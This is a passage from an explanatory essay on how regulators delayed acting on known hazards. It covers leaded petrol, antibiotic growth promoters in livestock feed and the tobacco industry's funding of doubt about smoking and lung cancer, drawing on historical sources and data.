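He then looked for samples that industry had not contaminated. He measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age, in tuna from deep in the Pacific and in datable layers of Greenland ice. He estimated from these that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancestors had before metalworking. In a 1965 article he argued that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical, and that researchers should reserve "natural" for levels from before human pollution.

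Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article for the journal and recommended publishing it so that readers could see how naive Patterson was. He accepted that people had changed their own body chemistry, but thought the body had adapted to the lead. Patterson replied that a few thousand years was far too short for such an adaptation to evolve.

In a 1992 letter to Needleman, which gives only his side, Patterson wrote that representatives of the Ethyl Corporation had offered to fund research that would support their cause. He said that after he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his university's trustees tried to get him dismissed.

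Kehoe and Patterson both testified before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on pollution in 1966. Kehoe said that the amount of lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen while traffic grew. But he had taken more of his early samples at industrial sites, which could have produced the decline. Patterson cited measurements from a separate national network that showed an increase. He also questioned Kehoe's view that people either had lead poisoning or did not. He argued that harm increases gradually with the dose, so people who never see a doctor may still be affected.

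Better instruments contributed to Patterson's success. Mielke notes that nobody could measure such small amounts of lead before the 1940s, so even a generously funded rival could not have made Patterson's measurements in 1926. But the government could have studied garage workers and drivers for longer, as its own experts had asked it to.

Patterson had shown that the lead in people's bodies was not natural, but he had not shown how much harm it did. When the government finally limited lead in petrol, its staff chose not to rely on his work. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, explain that the staff could not convert his findings into a permissible amount of lead per gallon, and feared that the whole rule would be struck down if the industry discredited him in court.

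### The catalytic converter and the health rule

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new EPA the authority that Cumming had lacked. The Act also made car makers cut other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide. They preferred to do this with a *catalytic converter*, a device in the exhaust system that uses platinum to turn harmful gases into less harmful ones, but lead ruins the platinum.

*Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) reports that General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters to its new models and that lead would therefore have to be removed from petrol. General Motors had discovered leaded petrol, but it now needed unleaded petrol to sell its cars. It also had less to lose, because it had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

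The EPA made one rule to protect catalytic converters and another to protect health. The converter rule required filling stations to offer petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded petrol contained up to 4 grams. New cars began to need this fuel in 1975.

The health rule was for older cars, which could have kept burning leaded petrol for years. Kenneth Bridbord, a doctor, and David Hanson, who had just left graduate school, drafted most of it. Their first proposal, in February 1972, relied on an equation that linked lead in the air to lead in the blood. After critics showed that the equation ignored other sources of lead, a second version in January 1973 emphasised the contaminated dust and dirt that children swallow near busy roads.

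Much of the government opposed the campaign against leaded petrol. The federal health department said there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public, and many doctors worried that the campaign would divert attention from lead paint, which was poisoning children more severely. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, any rule that might require more oil looked politically impossible. Industry witnesses said as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rules.

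An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, went to court to force a decision, and in October 1973 the judges gave the EPA 30 days to make one. The agency issued the health rule on 6 December, aiming to cut national lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent from 1971 levels by 1980.

By then the EPA argued for a different burden of proof, saying that the Clean Air Act allowed sensible precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm. The Ethyl Corporation sued over the agency's rule limiting lead in petrol, and a three-judge panel set the rule aside in January 1975. The full appeals court reversed that decision in March 1976, and the rule took effect that year after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

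In the early 1980s a new administration looked for regulations to weaken. Bridbord and Hanson credit Joel Schwartz, who joined the EPA after they left, with protecting the lead rule and doing the analyses that later justified removing lead completely. His work showed that children's blood lead had fallen along with the use of leaded petrol. The EPA's 1985 cost-benefit study supported a further cut, and a rapid phasedown began on 1 January 1986. A few years later, however, economic analysis helped to defeat the American ban on asbestos.

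### How much the converter achieved

Mielke says the catalytic converter was the reason for removing lead from petrol. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) gives equal weight to the discovery that lead was poisoning children. Bridbord and Hanson, who wrote the health rule themselves, put most weight on it.

Even without a health rule, leaded petrol would have disappeared gradually as drivers scrapped old cars. If they replaced a tenth of all cars each year, half the cars on the road would still have been burning it after five years. The health rule reduced the lead from those cars. It also protected the policy in case engineers invented a lead-tolerant converter, and it gave countries that did not require converters a reason to remove lead.

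Without a converter requirement to speed the change, New Zealand acted slowly on the health evidence. An official advisory board recommended removing lead on health grounds in 1981, and by 1988 local studies had linked children's lead levels to worse behaviour and school performance, but leaded petrol stayed on sale until 1996. Officials had asked for a survey of blood lead levels in the population before making any decision, with the support of Associated Octel, which supplied the additive. Wilson and Horrocks also blame the health department's lack of environmental epidemiologists and the limits of the country's only refinery, so the delay cannot be attributed to the demand for more evidence alone.

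The Soviet Union is a counterexample, since it began removing lead in the late 1960s, before General Motors announced its converters. But in the United States the converter probably made the end of leaded petrol close to inevitable, while the health evidence brought that end forward by some years. Car makers adopted the converter, however, to meet health limits on other pollutants.

### What happened to children's blood

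In the late 1970s nearly 80 per cent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per decilitre of blood. By the early 1990s fewer than 5 per cent did. Governments were also removing lead from paint and plumbing in those years, so taking it out of petrol was not the only cause of the fall.

Evidence from other countries supports this. In 1999, Valerie Thomas, one of Angrand's co-authors, reviewed 17 studies from five continents. The typical correlation between lead in petrol and lead in blood was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. There are exceptions, such as Christchurch in New Zealand, where blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 although the lead content of petrol had not changed.

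*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) puts the pre-industrial blood lead level at 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. Virtually every American child in the late 1970s had more than 5, over 300 times as much. Researchers therefore had no unexposed group for comparison, just as contamination had spoiled Kehoe's comparisons. They could not study the effects of levels below 10 micrograms until the phase-out had brought enough children below that level. Some of the best evidence for the limit therefore became available only after it was in force.

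Needleman found in 1979 that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse in the classroom, and later studies linked even low exposure to lower IQ. Chen and colleagues estimate that childhood lead exposure still costs the world more than $3.4 trillion a year. That figure covers all sources, including battery recycling and coal as well as petrol. Cars released more than nine million tonnes of lead. Much of it remains in the soil, and lead from petrol still makes up about 30 to 40 per cent of the lead in London's air.

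### Two years in, sixty years out

Needleman wrote that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to take it out. The dates roughly support him:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Discovery (December 1921) to first sale (February 1923) | 14 months |
| Discovery to use in about 90 per cent of American petrol (1930) | about 8 years |
| Clark's warning (October 1922) to the start of the health rule (1976) | about 53 years |
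| Surgeon General's conference (May 1925) to the rapid American phasedown (January 1986) | just over 60 years |
| First sale to the worldwide end of sales for cars (2021) | 98 years |

The summary exaggerates the contrast because it compares the start of sales with the near-completion of removal. The adoption lag was about eight years if measured to 1930. The warning lag was about 53 years if measured to the health rule of 1976, still more than six times as long.

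The American dates also leave out most of the world. Europe phased out leaded petrol between 1998 and 2005, as Needleman and Gee note in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, though small piston-engined aircraft still use it.

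## Antibiotics in animal feed: quick approval and a forty-year withdrawal

In 1925 the US Surgeon General had no legal power to stop the sale of leaded petrol, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could both approve antibiotics for animal feed and withdraw its approval. In 1977 it proposed withdrawing approval for penicillin and the tetracyclines, which farmers were feeding to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Farmers could legally continue doing this until January 2017.

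### Faster growth from factory waste

A *growth promoter* is an antibiotic given to healthy animals in small doses to make them gain weight faster or need less feed. Thomas Jukes and Robert Stokstad, at the American drug company Lederle, came across the effect while studying vitamin B12. Farmers wanted a cheap supplement for feeds based on maize and soybeans, and some of the microbes grown to make antibiotics also produced the vitamin. Over Christmas 1948 the two men fed chicks a poor diet of mostly soybean meal and added the microbe that makes the antibiotic chlortetracycline. These chicks outgrew others given only the purified vitamin. Lederle needed the microbe for its medicines, so at one point the researchers dug fermentation waste out of the company's dump to continue their work, as Kirchhelle recounts in *Pyrrhic Progress* (2020).

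A few years earlier, a team in Wisconsin had seen chicks grow faster on a different antibiotic but had not realised how valuable the discovery was. The finding went unused until researchers with a product to sell rediscovered it.

Jukes and Stokstad announced the effect in 1950, and by the middle of 1951 antibiotics were standard ingredients of chicken and turkey feed. Lederle had avoided needing a licence by selling fermentation residue as a vitamin supplement with an unspecified extra growth factor. The FDA followed in 1951 with rules for growth promoters, and it recommended doses of up to 50 grams per ton of feed. By 1962, according to one estimate, 99 per cent of American poultry, 90 per cent of pigs and 30 per cent of beef cattle were eating feed containing antibiotics.

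Farmers bought these feeds without a reliable estimate of the extra growth. The early trials used few animals for short periods, and researchers in other countries could not always reproduce the results. One advertisement promised gains up to 18 per cent greater than with feeds containing a single antibiotic. Later research found only a small effect on clean, well-run farms and a larger one where hygiene was poor. The journalist Sharon Levy reports in *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock* (2014) that low doses can help young pigs and chickens somewhat, but often by too little to pay for the drugs.

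Farming became much more efficient while growth promoters were in use. A chicken ate 4 pounds of feed for every pound of meat in 1945, and only 2.5 in 1960. But breeding, vaccines and housing were also improving, and by 2018, when American farmers could no longer use medically important antibiotics for growth, the figure had fallen to 1.82.

### How a weak dose spreads resistance

A dose too weak to kill most bacteria can still change which ones are most common. In a hypothetical example, one gut bacterium in a million resists the drug in the feed, and the drug slows the others enough that the resistant ones leave 10 per cent more offspring per generation. After 145 generations the two kinds are equally common, because 1.1 to the power 145 is about a million. If the bacteria divide three times a day, this takes about seven weeks, roughly as long as a chicken raised for meat lived in 1995.

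Bacteria can also pass resistance to one another, even between species. Many resistance genes are on *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange, and a single plasmid may carry resistance to several antibiotics. A harmless bacterium in a pig's gut can therefore make Salmonella resistant, and feeding the pig one drug can favour bacteria that resist several. People pick up these bacteria from handling animals and from meat, and possibly from manure that reaches soil and water.

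In a 1974 experiment, the microbiologist Stuart Levy added the antibiotic oxytetracycline to chicken feed on a small farm. Resistant bacteria soon dominated the chickens' guts, and within six months the people living on the farm carried them too. The bacteria resisted several antibiotics, although the chickens had received only one. Six months after Levy's team removed the drug from the feed, most of the people no longer carried bacteria resistant to it.

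A study of one farm cannot show how many patients die because of growth promoters, and nobody has produced a good estimate since. Hoelzer, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks*, found compelling evidence for every step from antibiotic use on farms to resistant infections in people, but could not say what share of those infections farms cause. They worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American charity that campaigned for restrictions. American health officials estimated in 2013 that resistant infections killed at least 23,000 people a year in the United States, but that figure includes deaths from resistance that arose from treating patients.

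### Swann's partial ban

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that people who took too little of it could make their microbes resistant. By the early 1950s, commentators on both sides of the Atlantic were raising similar concerns about farm animals. The American warnings were partly about farmers treating cows' udder infections with antibiotics sold without a prescription. Scientists did not yet know how readily bacteria share resistance genes, so these warnings gave officials much less reason to act than the evidence of the 1960s did.

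In 1969 a British government committee chaired by Michael Swann published the first major official warning. It recommended that farmers use antibiotics as growth promoters only if the drugs had little or no value for treating people or animals. Britain then banned penicillin and the tetracyclines for this purpose. The European Community restricted them in 1970, according to *Policies and strategies to control antimicrobial resistance in livestock production* (Beber, Aragrande and Canali, 2025).

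The warning lag from the Swann report to these first rules was very short, but the rules achieved little. Vets could still prescribe the restricted drugs, and a black market supplied farmers who had no prescription. A 1975 study found resistant bacteria in every British pig it examined. Raphael Braude, who supported the use of antibiotics in farming, estimated that prescriptions for farm animals grew by about 15 per cent a year between 1973 and 1975. Kirchhelle treats Braude's figures with caution, but they suggest that farmers had partly replaced growth promoters with larger doses of the same drugs.

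### The FDA's 1977 proposal

The microbiologist Stanley Falkow raised the issue in a 1970 lecture at the US Department of Agriculture. Afterwards someone took him aside and told him he was "dabbling with price of pork", as he recalled to Schwartz (2014), in *Inside an Early Attempt to Restrict Antibiotic Use on Farms*.

The FDA first proposed restrictions in 1972. After industry and scientists objected, it gave manufacturers a year to show that their products were safe and let them keep selling in the meantime. By 1974 eight companies had submitted 21 studies of Salmonella in animals. FDA scientists found omissions or other problems in almost every study, but the agency dropped its plan because it lacked reliable evidence of its own. The companies kept their approvals without having shown that the drugs were safe.

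Donald Kennedy, a Stanford biologist, became head of the FDA in April 1977. Eleven days later he announced that he would ban penicillin and the tetracyclines as growth promoters. The formal proposals, which followed in August and October, also covered low doses meant to prevent disease. Kennedy also wanted vets to control other antibiotics in feed.

The proposals offered the manufacturers a hearing but did not take any drug off the market. The FDA believed that it could not withdraw an approval against a company's wishes without a formal hearing similar to a trial, and it would have to repeat the procedure for each product. In November 1977 officials expected the hearings to delay any action until at least late 1978.

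The hearings never took place because Congress intervened. The manufacturer American Cyanamid claimed that banning antibiotics in feed would cost consumers $2.1 billion a year. The FDA put the cost of switching to substitutes at $65 million to $74 million. Government economists found that the highest industry estimates relied on assumptions such as a ban on every growth promoter or a large fall in production. But farmers had already begun writing to their representatives, following instructions from Cyanamid that included how to address the envelope.

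Representative Jamie Whitten of Mississippi, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget, threatened to cut it if Kennedy went ahead. Kennedy's former aide Tom Grumbly told Schwartz that the health secretary, Joseph Califano, feared that other parts of his department would lose money too. The administration agreed to wait for more research, and in 1978 Congress told the FDA to take no action until the National Academy of Sciences had completed a new study.

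The Academy reported in March 1980 that the dangers were "neither proven nor disproven". It added that a comprehensive study of how low doses in feed affected human health was not feasible. Congress nevertheless provided $1.5 million for a "definitive" study and told the FDA to wait for that as well.

The results came out in 1984 and again neither proved nor disproved harm. The following month a study from the Centers for Disease Control linked resistant Salmonella infections in people to cattle that had received antibiotics. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had forced a decision on leaded petrol, asked the government to suspend the drugs immediately. In November 1985 the health secretary refused because the FDA had found no imminent hazard.

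### Thirty-four years without a hearing

The proposals remained officially open for another 26 years. Health and environmental groups petitioned the FDA in 1999 and 2005 to act on them, and in May 2011 a coalition led by the Natural Resources Defense Council sued. That December the agency withdrew the proposals, saying that hearings would take too long and that it would seek voluntary changes from the manufacturers instead.

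In March 2012 federal judge Theodore Katz ordered the FDA to go ahead with the 1977 proceedings and ban the uses in question unless manufacturers proved them safe. In June he ruled that the promise of voluntary action was not a valid reason to reject the petitions. He wrote that it was unclear why the companies would contest a formal withdrawal if they really meant to cooperate. The FDA appealed, and in July 2014 an appeals court reversed both rulings, holding that the agency could decide whether to start or continue such proceedings.

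The law professor Lisa Heinzerling argues in *The FDA's Continuing Incapacity on Livestock Antibiotics* that the agency misread its own law and could have withdrawn the approvals without trial-like hearings. If she is right, the agency caused part of the delay itself. But simpler hearings would not have helped Kennedy in 1978, when Congress was threatening the agency's budget. They would have made more difference after 1985, when the FDA was no longer waiting for a study that Congress had ordered.

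The FDA's experience with another group of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones, shows that its fear of hearings was reasonable. It approved them for poultry in 1995 and 1996 and began withdrawing them in 2000 because of resistance. The withdrawal took five years, although it involved only one group of drugs that had been on sale for less than a decade.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a much larger one. If a group's campaign succeeds, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a large group, each person's share of the benefit is small and one more contribution hardly changes the outcome, so most people leave the work to others. A company with millions at stake will pay for a campaign even if its competitors contribute nothing.

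In 1977 the American market for growth promoters was worth about $118 million a year. If ten companies had shared it equally, each would have had almost $12 million in annual sales to defend. Divided among roughly 220 million Americans, it comes to 54 cents each. A ban would have given most Americans a slightly better chance that an antibiotic would work if they needed one years later. Few people would write to Congress about that, and those who later caught a resistant infection would probably never know whether it had come from a farm.

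American farmers were also numerous, so Olson's theory suggests that most of them would have left the lobbying to others. Cyanamid overcame this with instructions that made it easy for each farmer to write a letter. When the FDA held informal hearings in 1978 on its plan to require prescriptions, 174 witnesses opposed the plan and 15 supported it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built on Olson's idea by classifying policies according to whom they help and whom they harm. When a policy would hurt a few people and help many a little, he expected it to fail unless a skilled campaigner or a scandal drew the public's attention. He called this *entrepreneurial politics*. Kennedy was such a campaigner, but he had little public support and soon returned to Stanford. The original approval was the reverse case, which Wilson called *client politics*. Drug companies and farmers received most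 of the benefit, and the risk was spread so widely that hardly anyone objected.

Kennedy compared antibiotics to common land that each user wears out a little for everyone else. The comparison applied even among farmers, who also need antibiotics to treat sick animals. If only one farmer gave up growth promoters, he would bear the full cost but barely slow the spread of resistance. This is a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each person gains by leaving it to others.

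Food Ingredients First's *Global livestock antimicrobial use set to rise nearly 30% by 2040* reports recent estimates from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that severe resistance could cost livestock producers about $318 billion by 2040, compared with about $53 billion for the most disruptive way of ending growth promotion. A ban would not necessarily save the difference, because resistance would also arise from other uses of antibiotics. But the estimates suggest that farmers as a group could benefit from a limit that many would oppose individually.

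Olson's and Wilson's theories don't fully explain the American delay. Some scientists sincerely doubted the danger, and Jukes, who defended growth promoters all his life, believed they were necessary to feed the world. Sweden and Denmark also faced concentrated costs, but they acted much earlier.

### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

A company seeking approval for a new drug has to show that it is safe, and earns nothing from it until the FDA agrees. Once the drug is on sale, the company benefits from delay. Formally, the manufacturers would still have had to prove safety at a hearing, but they could keep selling as long as no hearing took place. In practice, the burden of proof had shifted to the FDA, as it had fallen on the critics of leaded petrol.

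Approval also leads to lock-in, as happened with asbestos in the chlorine industry. By 1977 American farmers had spent 25 years building larger and more crowded farms, where disease spreads easily and antibiotics save labour. Refusing approval is much easier than withdrawing it. European governments approved the antibiotic avoparcin as a growth promoter in the 1970s and had to ban it two decades later. The United States never approved it, so American farmers did not have to stop using it.

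### New labels in 2017

In December 2013 the FDA asked the manufacturers of medically important antibiotics to remove growth promotion from their labels within three years and to put the remaining uses in feed and water under a vet's control. Twenty-five of the 26 companies soon agreed. They accounted for 99.95 per cent of sales in 2011, and the other company apparently made a drug only for fish. The change was complete in January 2017.

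The companies probably agreed so readily because they had little to lose. Farmers could still give the same drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease, often at similar doses. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Gaps in FDA's Antibiotics Policy* examined the labels of all 287 affected products. Farmers could use 66 of them to prevent disease, for any length of time, at doses entirely within the range for growth promotion. Antibiotics that doctors do not use also remained available as growth promoters.

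In 2026 more than 100 antibiotics for feed still had no defined time limit on their use, according to the campaign group Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026). The FDA has asked manufacturers to add limits, but compliance is again voluntary.

Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by a third between 2016 and 2017. By 2023 they were about 37 per cent below their 2015 peak. The FDA reports that sales then rose by 16 per cent in 2024, the latest year with figures, which reversed more than a quarter of the reduction and left them 27 per cent below the peak.

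The trend also varies between animals. Farm Forward calculates that between 2016 and 2024 antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55 per cent for chickens, 17 per cent for cattle and 13 per cent for pigs, but rose by 14 per cent for turkeys. Shoppers' demand for chicken raised without antibiotics probably explains some of the difference. These figures cover sales, and they don't show how much farmers still use to promote growth. Since 2017 the official statistics have counted every sale of a medically important antibiotic as medical treatment, because the labels no longer mention growth.

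### Sweden, Denmark and the European Union

| Place | End of growth promotion | Years after the Swann report |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1986, all antibiotics | 17 |
| Denmark | 1999, all antibiotics for pigs | 30 |
| European Union | 2006, all antibiotics | 37 |
| United States | 2017, medically important antibiotics only | 48 |

Sweden acted first, partly because consumers worried about traces of antibiotics in their food. When it joined the European Union in 1995, it added to the pressure for stricter rules elsewhere.

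Denmark's ban followed research by Frank Aarestrup, a vet. In 1995 he reported that 80 per cent of the chickens he sampled on conventional farms, and none from organic farms, carried bacteria resistant to vancomycin, a last-resort drug for serious infections. The conventional farms were using avoparcin, which the rules allowed because doctors did not prescribe it. But avoparcin is chemically similar to vancomycin, so bacteria that resisted one could resist the other. Swann's distinction between medical and farm antibiotics did not account for this risk.

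Denmark banned avoparcin that year, and the European Union followed in 1997. Denmark also limited vets' profits from selling antibiotics, which had provided up to a third of many vets' income. Vancomycin-resistant bacteria then became much less common in Danish pigs. A Dutch study found a similar fall in farm animals and healthy people within two years of the avoparcin ban.

Danish pig production grew throughout these reforms, from 18.4 million weaned pigs in 1992 to 27.1 million in 2008, an increase of 47 per cent. Over the same period, antibiotic use per kilogram of pig fell by more than half. The death rate rose for some years after 1994, but by 2008 it was about the same as in 1992. A vet at the Danish Agriculture and Food Council put the extra cost of raising a pig without growth promoters at about one euro.

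These figures are strong evidence against the American industry's warnings of ruin, though they do not show that the ban cost farmers nothing. Danish farmers also changed how they raised pigs, for example by leaving piglets with their mothers for longer, and production might have grown even faster without the ban. Denmark had advantages that other countries lacked. Farmers' cooperatives had long owned its dairies and slaughterhouses, and the government had started tracking antibiotic use before it set the limits, so it could show farmers the results and identify those who used too much.

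The European ban alone did not reduce total antibiotic use in the Netherlands, because farmers could still give the drugs to prevent disease. After the government introduced fines for overuse in 2009, use fell by more than half in three years. Since January 2022 European law has allowed preventive treatment only in exceptional cases, as Dimuccio, Conforti and colleagues explain in *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* (2026).

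A country with strict rules on farm antibiotics can still import resistant bacteria. In 2012 Danish researchers found E. coli resistant to both penicillins and cephalosporins, another important group of antibiotics, in 36 per cent of Danish chicken meat samples. Farmers in Denmark had never given their chickens cephalosporins. The researchers traced the bacteria to the birds' grandparents, which had received the drugs in Scotland.

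## Tobacco: an industry that financed doubt

The drug companies that sold antibiotics for animal feed fought limits mainly in Congress. Tobacco companies lobbied too, but from 1954 they also funded research to keep people unsure whether smoking caused cancer. Five studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, but American packets carried no health warning until 1966, and the companies disputed the evidence into the 1990s.

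### The cigarette machine

Before the 1880s, factory workers rolled every cigarette by hand. James Bonsack patented the first practical American rolling machine in 1881 (Porter 1969, *Origins of the American Tobacco Company*). By 1884 it could make 100,000 to 120,000 cigarettes a day, as many as 40 to 50 workers could roll by hand. The labour cost of a thousand cigarettes fell from about 96 cents in 1876 to just over 8 cents in 1895.

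Allen & Ginter, a firm in Richmond, tried the machine in 1883 and soon gave it up. The machine didn't work perfectly, and the firm apparently thought smokers would dislike machine-made cigarettes. James Buchanan Duke of Durham, North Carolina, leased some machines later that year, had his mechanics improve them and kept quiet about using them. In 1885 he was making most of his cigarettes by machine. Allen & Ginter returned to the machine in 1887, and Kinney, another large rival, adopted it in 1888. Adoption therefore took four years at Duke's firm, six at Allen & Ginter and seven at Kinney.

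A tax cut, as well as the machine, helped make cigarettes cheap. In 1883 the government reduced the tax on a thousand cigarettes from $1.75 to 50 cents, which saved more than the cost of rolling them by hand, and Duke halved his price to 5 cents for ten. The machines soon produced more cigarettes than smokers would buy, and manufacturers competed through advertising. Duke's firm spent $800,000 on it in 1889, a fifth of its sales. Manufacturers therefore depended on persuasion long before they had to respond to evidence that smoking causes cancer.

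### What the 1950 studies could show

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, and others suspected car exhaust and tarred roads. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, tested the possible causes with a *case-control study*, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking. For each one, they also questioned a patient, usually in the same hospital, who was of the same sex and similar age but had another disease.

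In the United States the medical student Ernest Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham had just published a similar study of 605 men with lung cancer. Doll and Hill reported both sets of results:

| Men in the two studies | With lung cancer | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| London: non-smokers | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| London: smokers who had 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| United States: less than one cigarette a day | 1.3% | 14.6% |
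| United States: more than 20 a day | 51.2% | 19.1% |

The London difference between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent looks small because nearly every man smoked. The men with lung cancer included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, or about 324 smokers for each non-smoker. The other men included 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers, or about 23 for each. Dividing 324 by 23 gives 14. Because lung cancer is rare, this means smokers were roughly 14 times as likely as non-smokers to develop it. Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* gives the same figure and puts the American one at nearly 7, but notes that researchers in 1950 had no established way to calculate or interpret such ratios. The London figure is imprecise because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer. If there had been four, it would have been 7.

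The interviewers nearly always knew who was supposed to have lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. But they had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer, and these people's answers resembled those of the other patients without the disease. The interviewers' expectations therefore had not produced the link between smoking and lung cancer.

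A case-control study can't prove by itself that smoking causes cancer. Doll and Hill considered whether some third factor might cause both, but could not think of one. Two of their findings also fit poorly with a causal link: patients who inhaled seemed to run no greater risk than those who didn't, and lung cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption. But some of the comparison patients may have been in hospital with other diseases that smoking causes, which would have hidden part of the effect, much as lead in Kehoe's control groups hid the effect of leaded petrol.

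Researchers next recorded the smoking habits of large groups of people and tracked their deaths. By 1954 two such studies, one of British doctors and one of American men, had found the same link between smoking and lung cancer. Wynder and Graham had meanwhile painted tobacco tar on mice, and about half of the animals developed tumours.

### The Plaza Hotel and the "Frank Statement"

In December 1953, with the mouse experiments in the news, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded them they would do better to support science than to shun it. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They declared that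 they did not believe their products injured health, and promised to pay for research into the question through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research.

In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Bero compares this promise with what the companies wrote in private. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, told his chairman that the council had begun as "a public relations effort". Respected scientists sat on the council's advisory board and reviewed some of its grants. But from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions, and between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects".

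Some people inside the companies accepted the evidence early. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research in February 1953 and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's lawyer Addison Yeaman wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Teague summarised studies any doctor could have read, so his report doesn't show that the companies had secret proof in 1954. Philip Morris did keep evidence secret later. It bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970 and did not publish the laboratory's findings that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

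The public learned most of this in the 1990s from whistleblowers and lawsuits. A 1998 settlement released millions of documents and dissolved the council. Few other industries have had to open their files, so nobody can say how unusual the tobacco companies were.

### How companies manufacture doubt

In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The epidemiologist David Michaels adapted the phrase for the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), in which he described other industries' use of the tobacco industry's method. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced it through disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, for which oil companies had their own projections. The historian Robert Proctor named the study of deliberately produced ignorance *agnotology*.

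One technique was to pay for research on other possible causes of the diseases linked to smoking. Law firms working for the companies funded studies of genes, stress and low-protein diets. Such studies could be sound, and some of those factors do affect health. But lawyers could also use the studies to argue to juries that smoking was only one of many possible causes.

Industry allies also asked for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and draws a parallel with current arguments about artificial intelligence. The doctor opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence", although the Surgeon General had declared a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer. Kehoe's promise to withdraw leaded petrol had been just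 as vague about the evidence required.

Sceptics were more useful to the industry if they appeared independent. The Swedish professor Ragnar Rylander coordinated Philip Morris's German research and testified as a scientific expert, until a commission at the University of Geneva concluded that he had acted as the industry's agent. Bero and a colleague examined 106 review articles on *passive smoking*, breathing other people's smoke. Reviews with a tobacco-affiliated author had about 90 times the odds of finding passive smoking harmless as other reviews did. The quality of the reviews did not explain their conclusions.

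The last step was to reach the press. In 1988 Philip Morris proposed to British tobacco companies that teams of scientists around the world "keep the controversy alive" over passive smoking. Of 180 North American newspaper articles on the subject from 1981 to 1995, 66 per cent left the impression that the research was controversial. The share that gave this impression stayed about the same while the evidence grew. Tobacco industry officials were cited in 52 per cent of the articles. Reporters who wanted a quotation from each side may have helped keep the controversy alive without any prompting.

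Tobacco companies may have borrowed parts of the method from sugar producers. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* disputes Michaels's account and credits sugar producers with inventing many of the techniques. Sugar companies set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The techniques could have spread through him, but his move doesn't prove that he taught them to anyone.

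### Fisher's objection

The most distinguished sceptic was Ronald Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics. In 1957 and 1958 he argued that the same gene might make people want to smoke and prone to lung cancer. In that case smokers would have more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. He supported this with data showing that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than non-identical ones. He also stressed Doll and Hill's odd result on inhaling. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers.

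Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959 with a short mathematical argument. If smoking has no effect and a gene explains the whole difference in lung cancer risk, then the share of smokers who carry the gene, divided by the share of non-smokers who do, must be at least as large as the ratio of their risks. For example, if 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers carry the gene, and only carriers get lung cancer, smokers will have nine times the risk. If people without the gene sometimes get the disease too, the ratio of risks will be lower than nine.

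Given the London ratio of 14, no more than one non-smoker in 14 could carry the gene, even if every smoker did. The gene would also have to multiply a carrier's risk by at least 14. Nobody knew of any gene like that, and genes could hardly explain a fifteenfold rise in deaths within 25 years. Later studies did find more lung cancer among people who inhaled. Fisher was right that genes influence smoking. Geneticists have since found a variant that affects both smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of cancer by only about 30 per cent.

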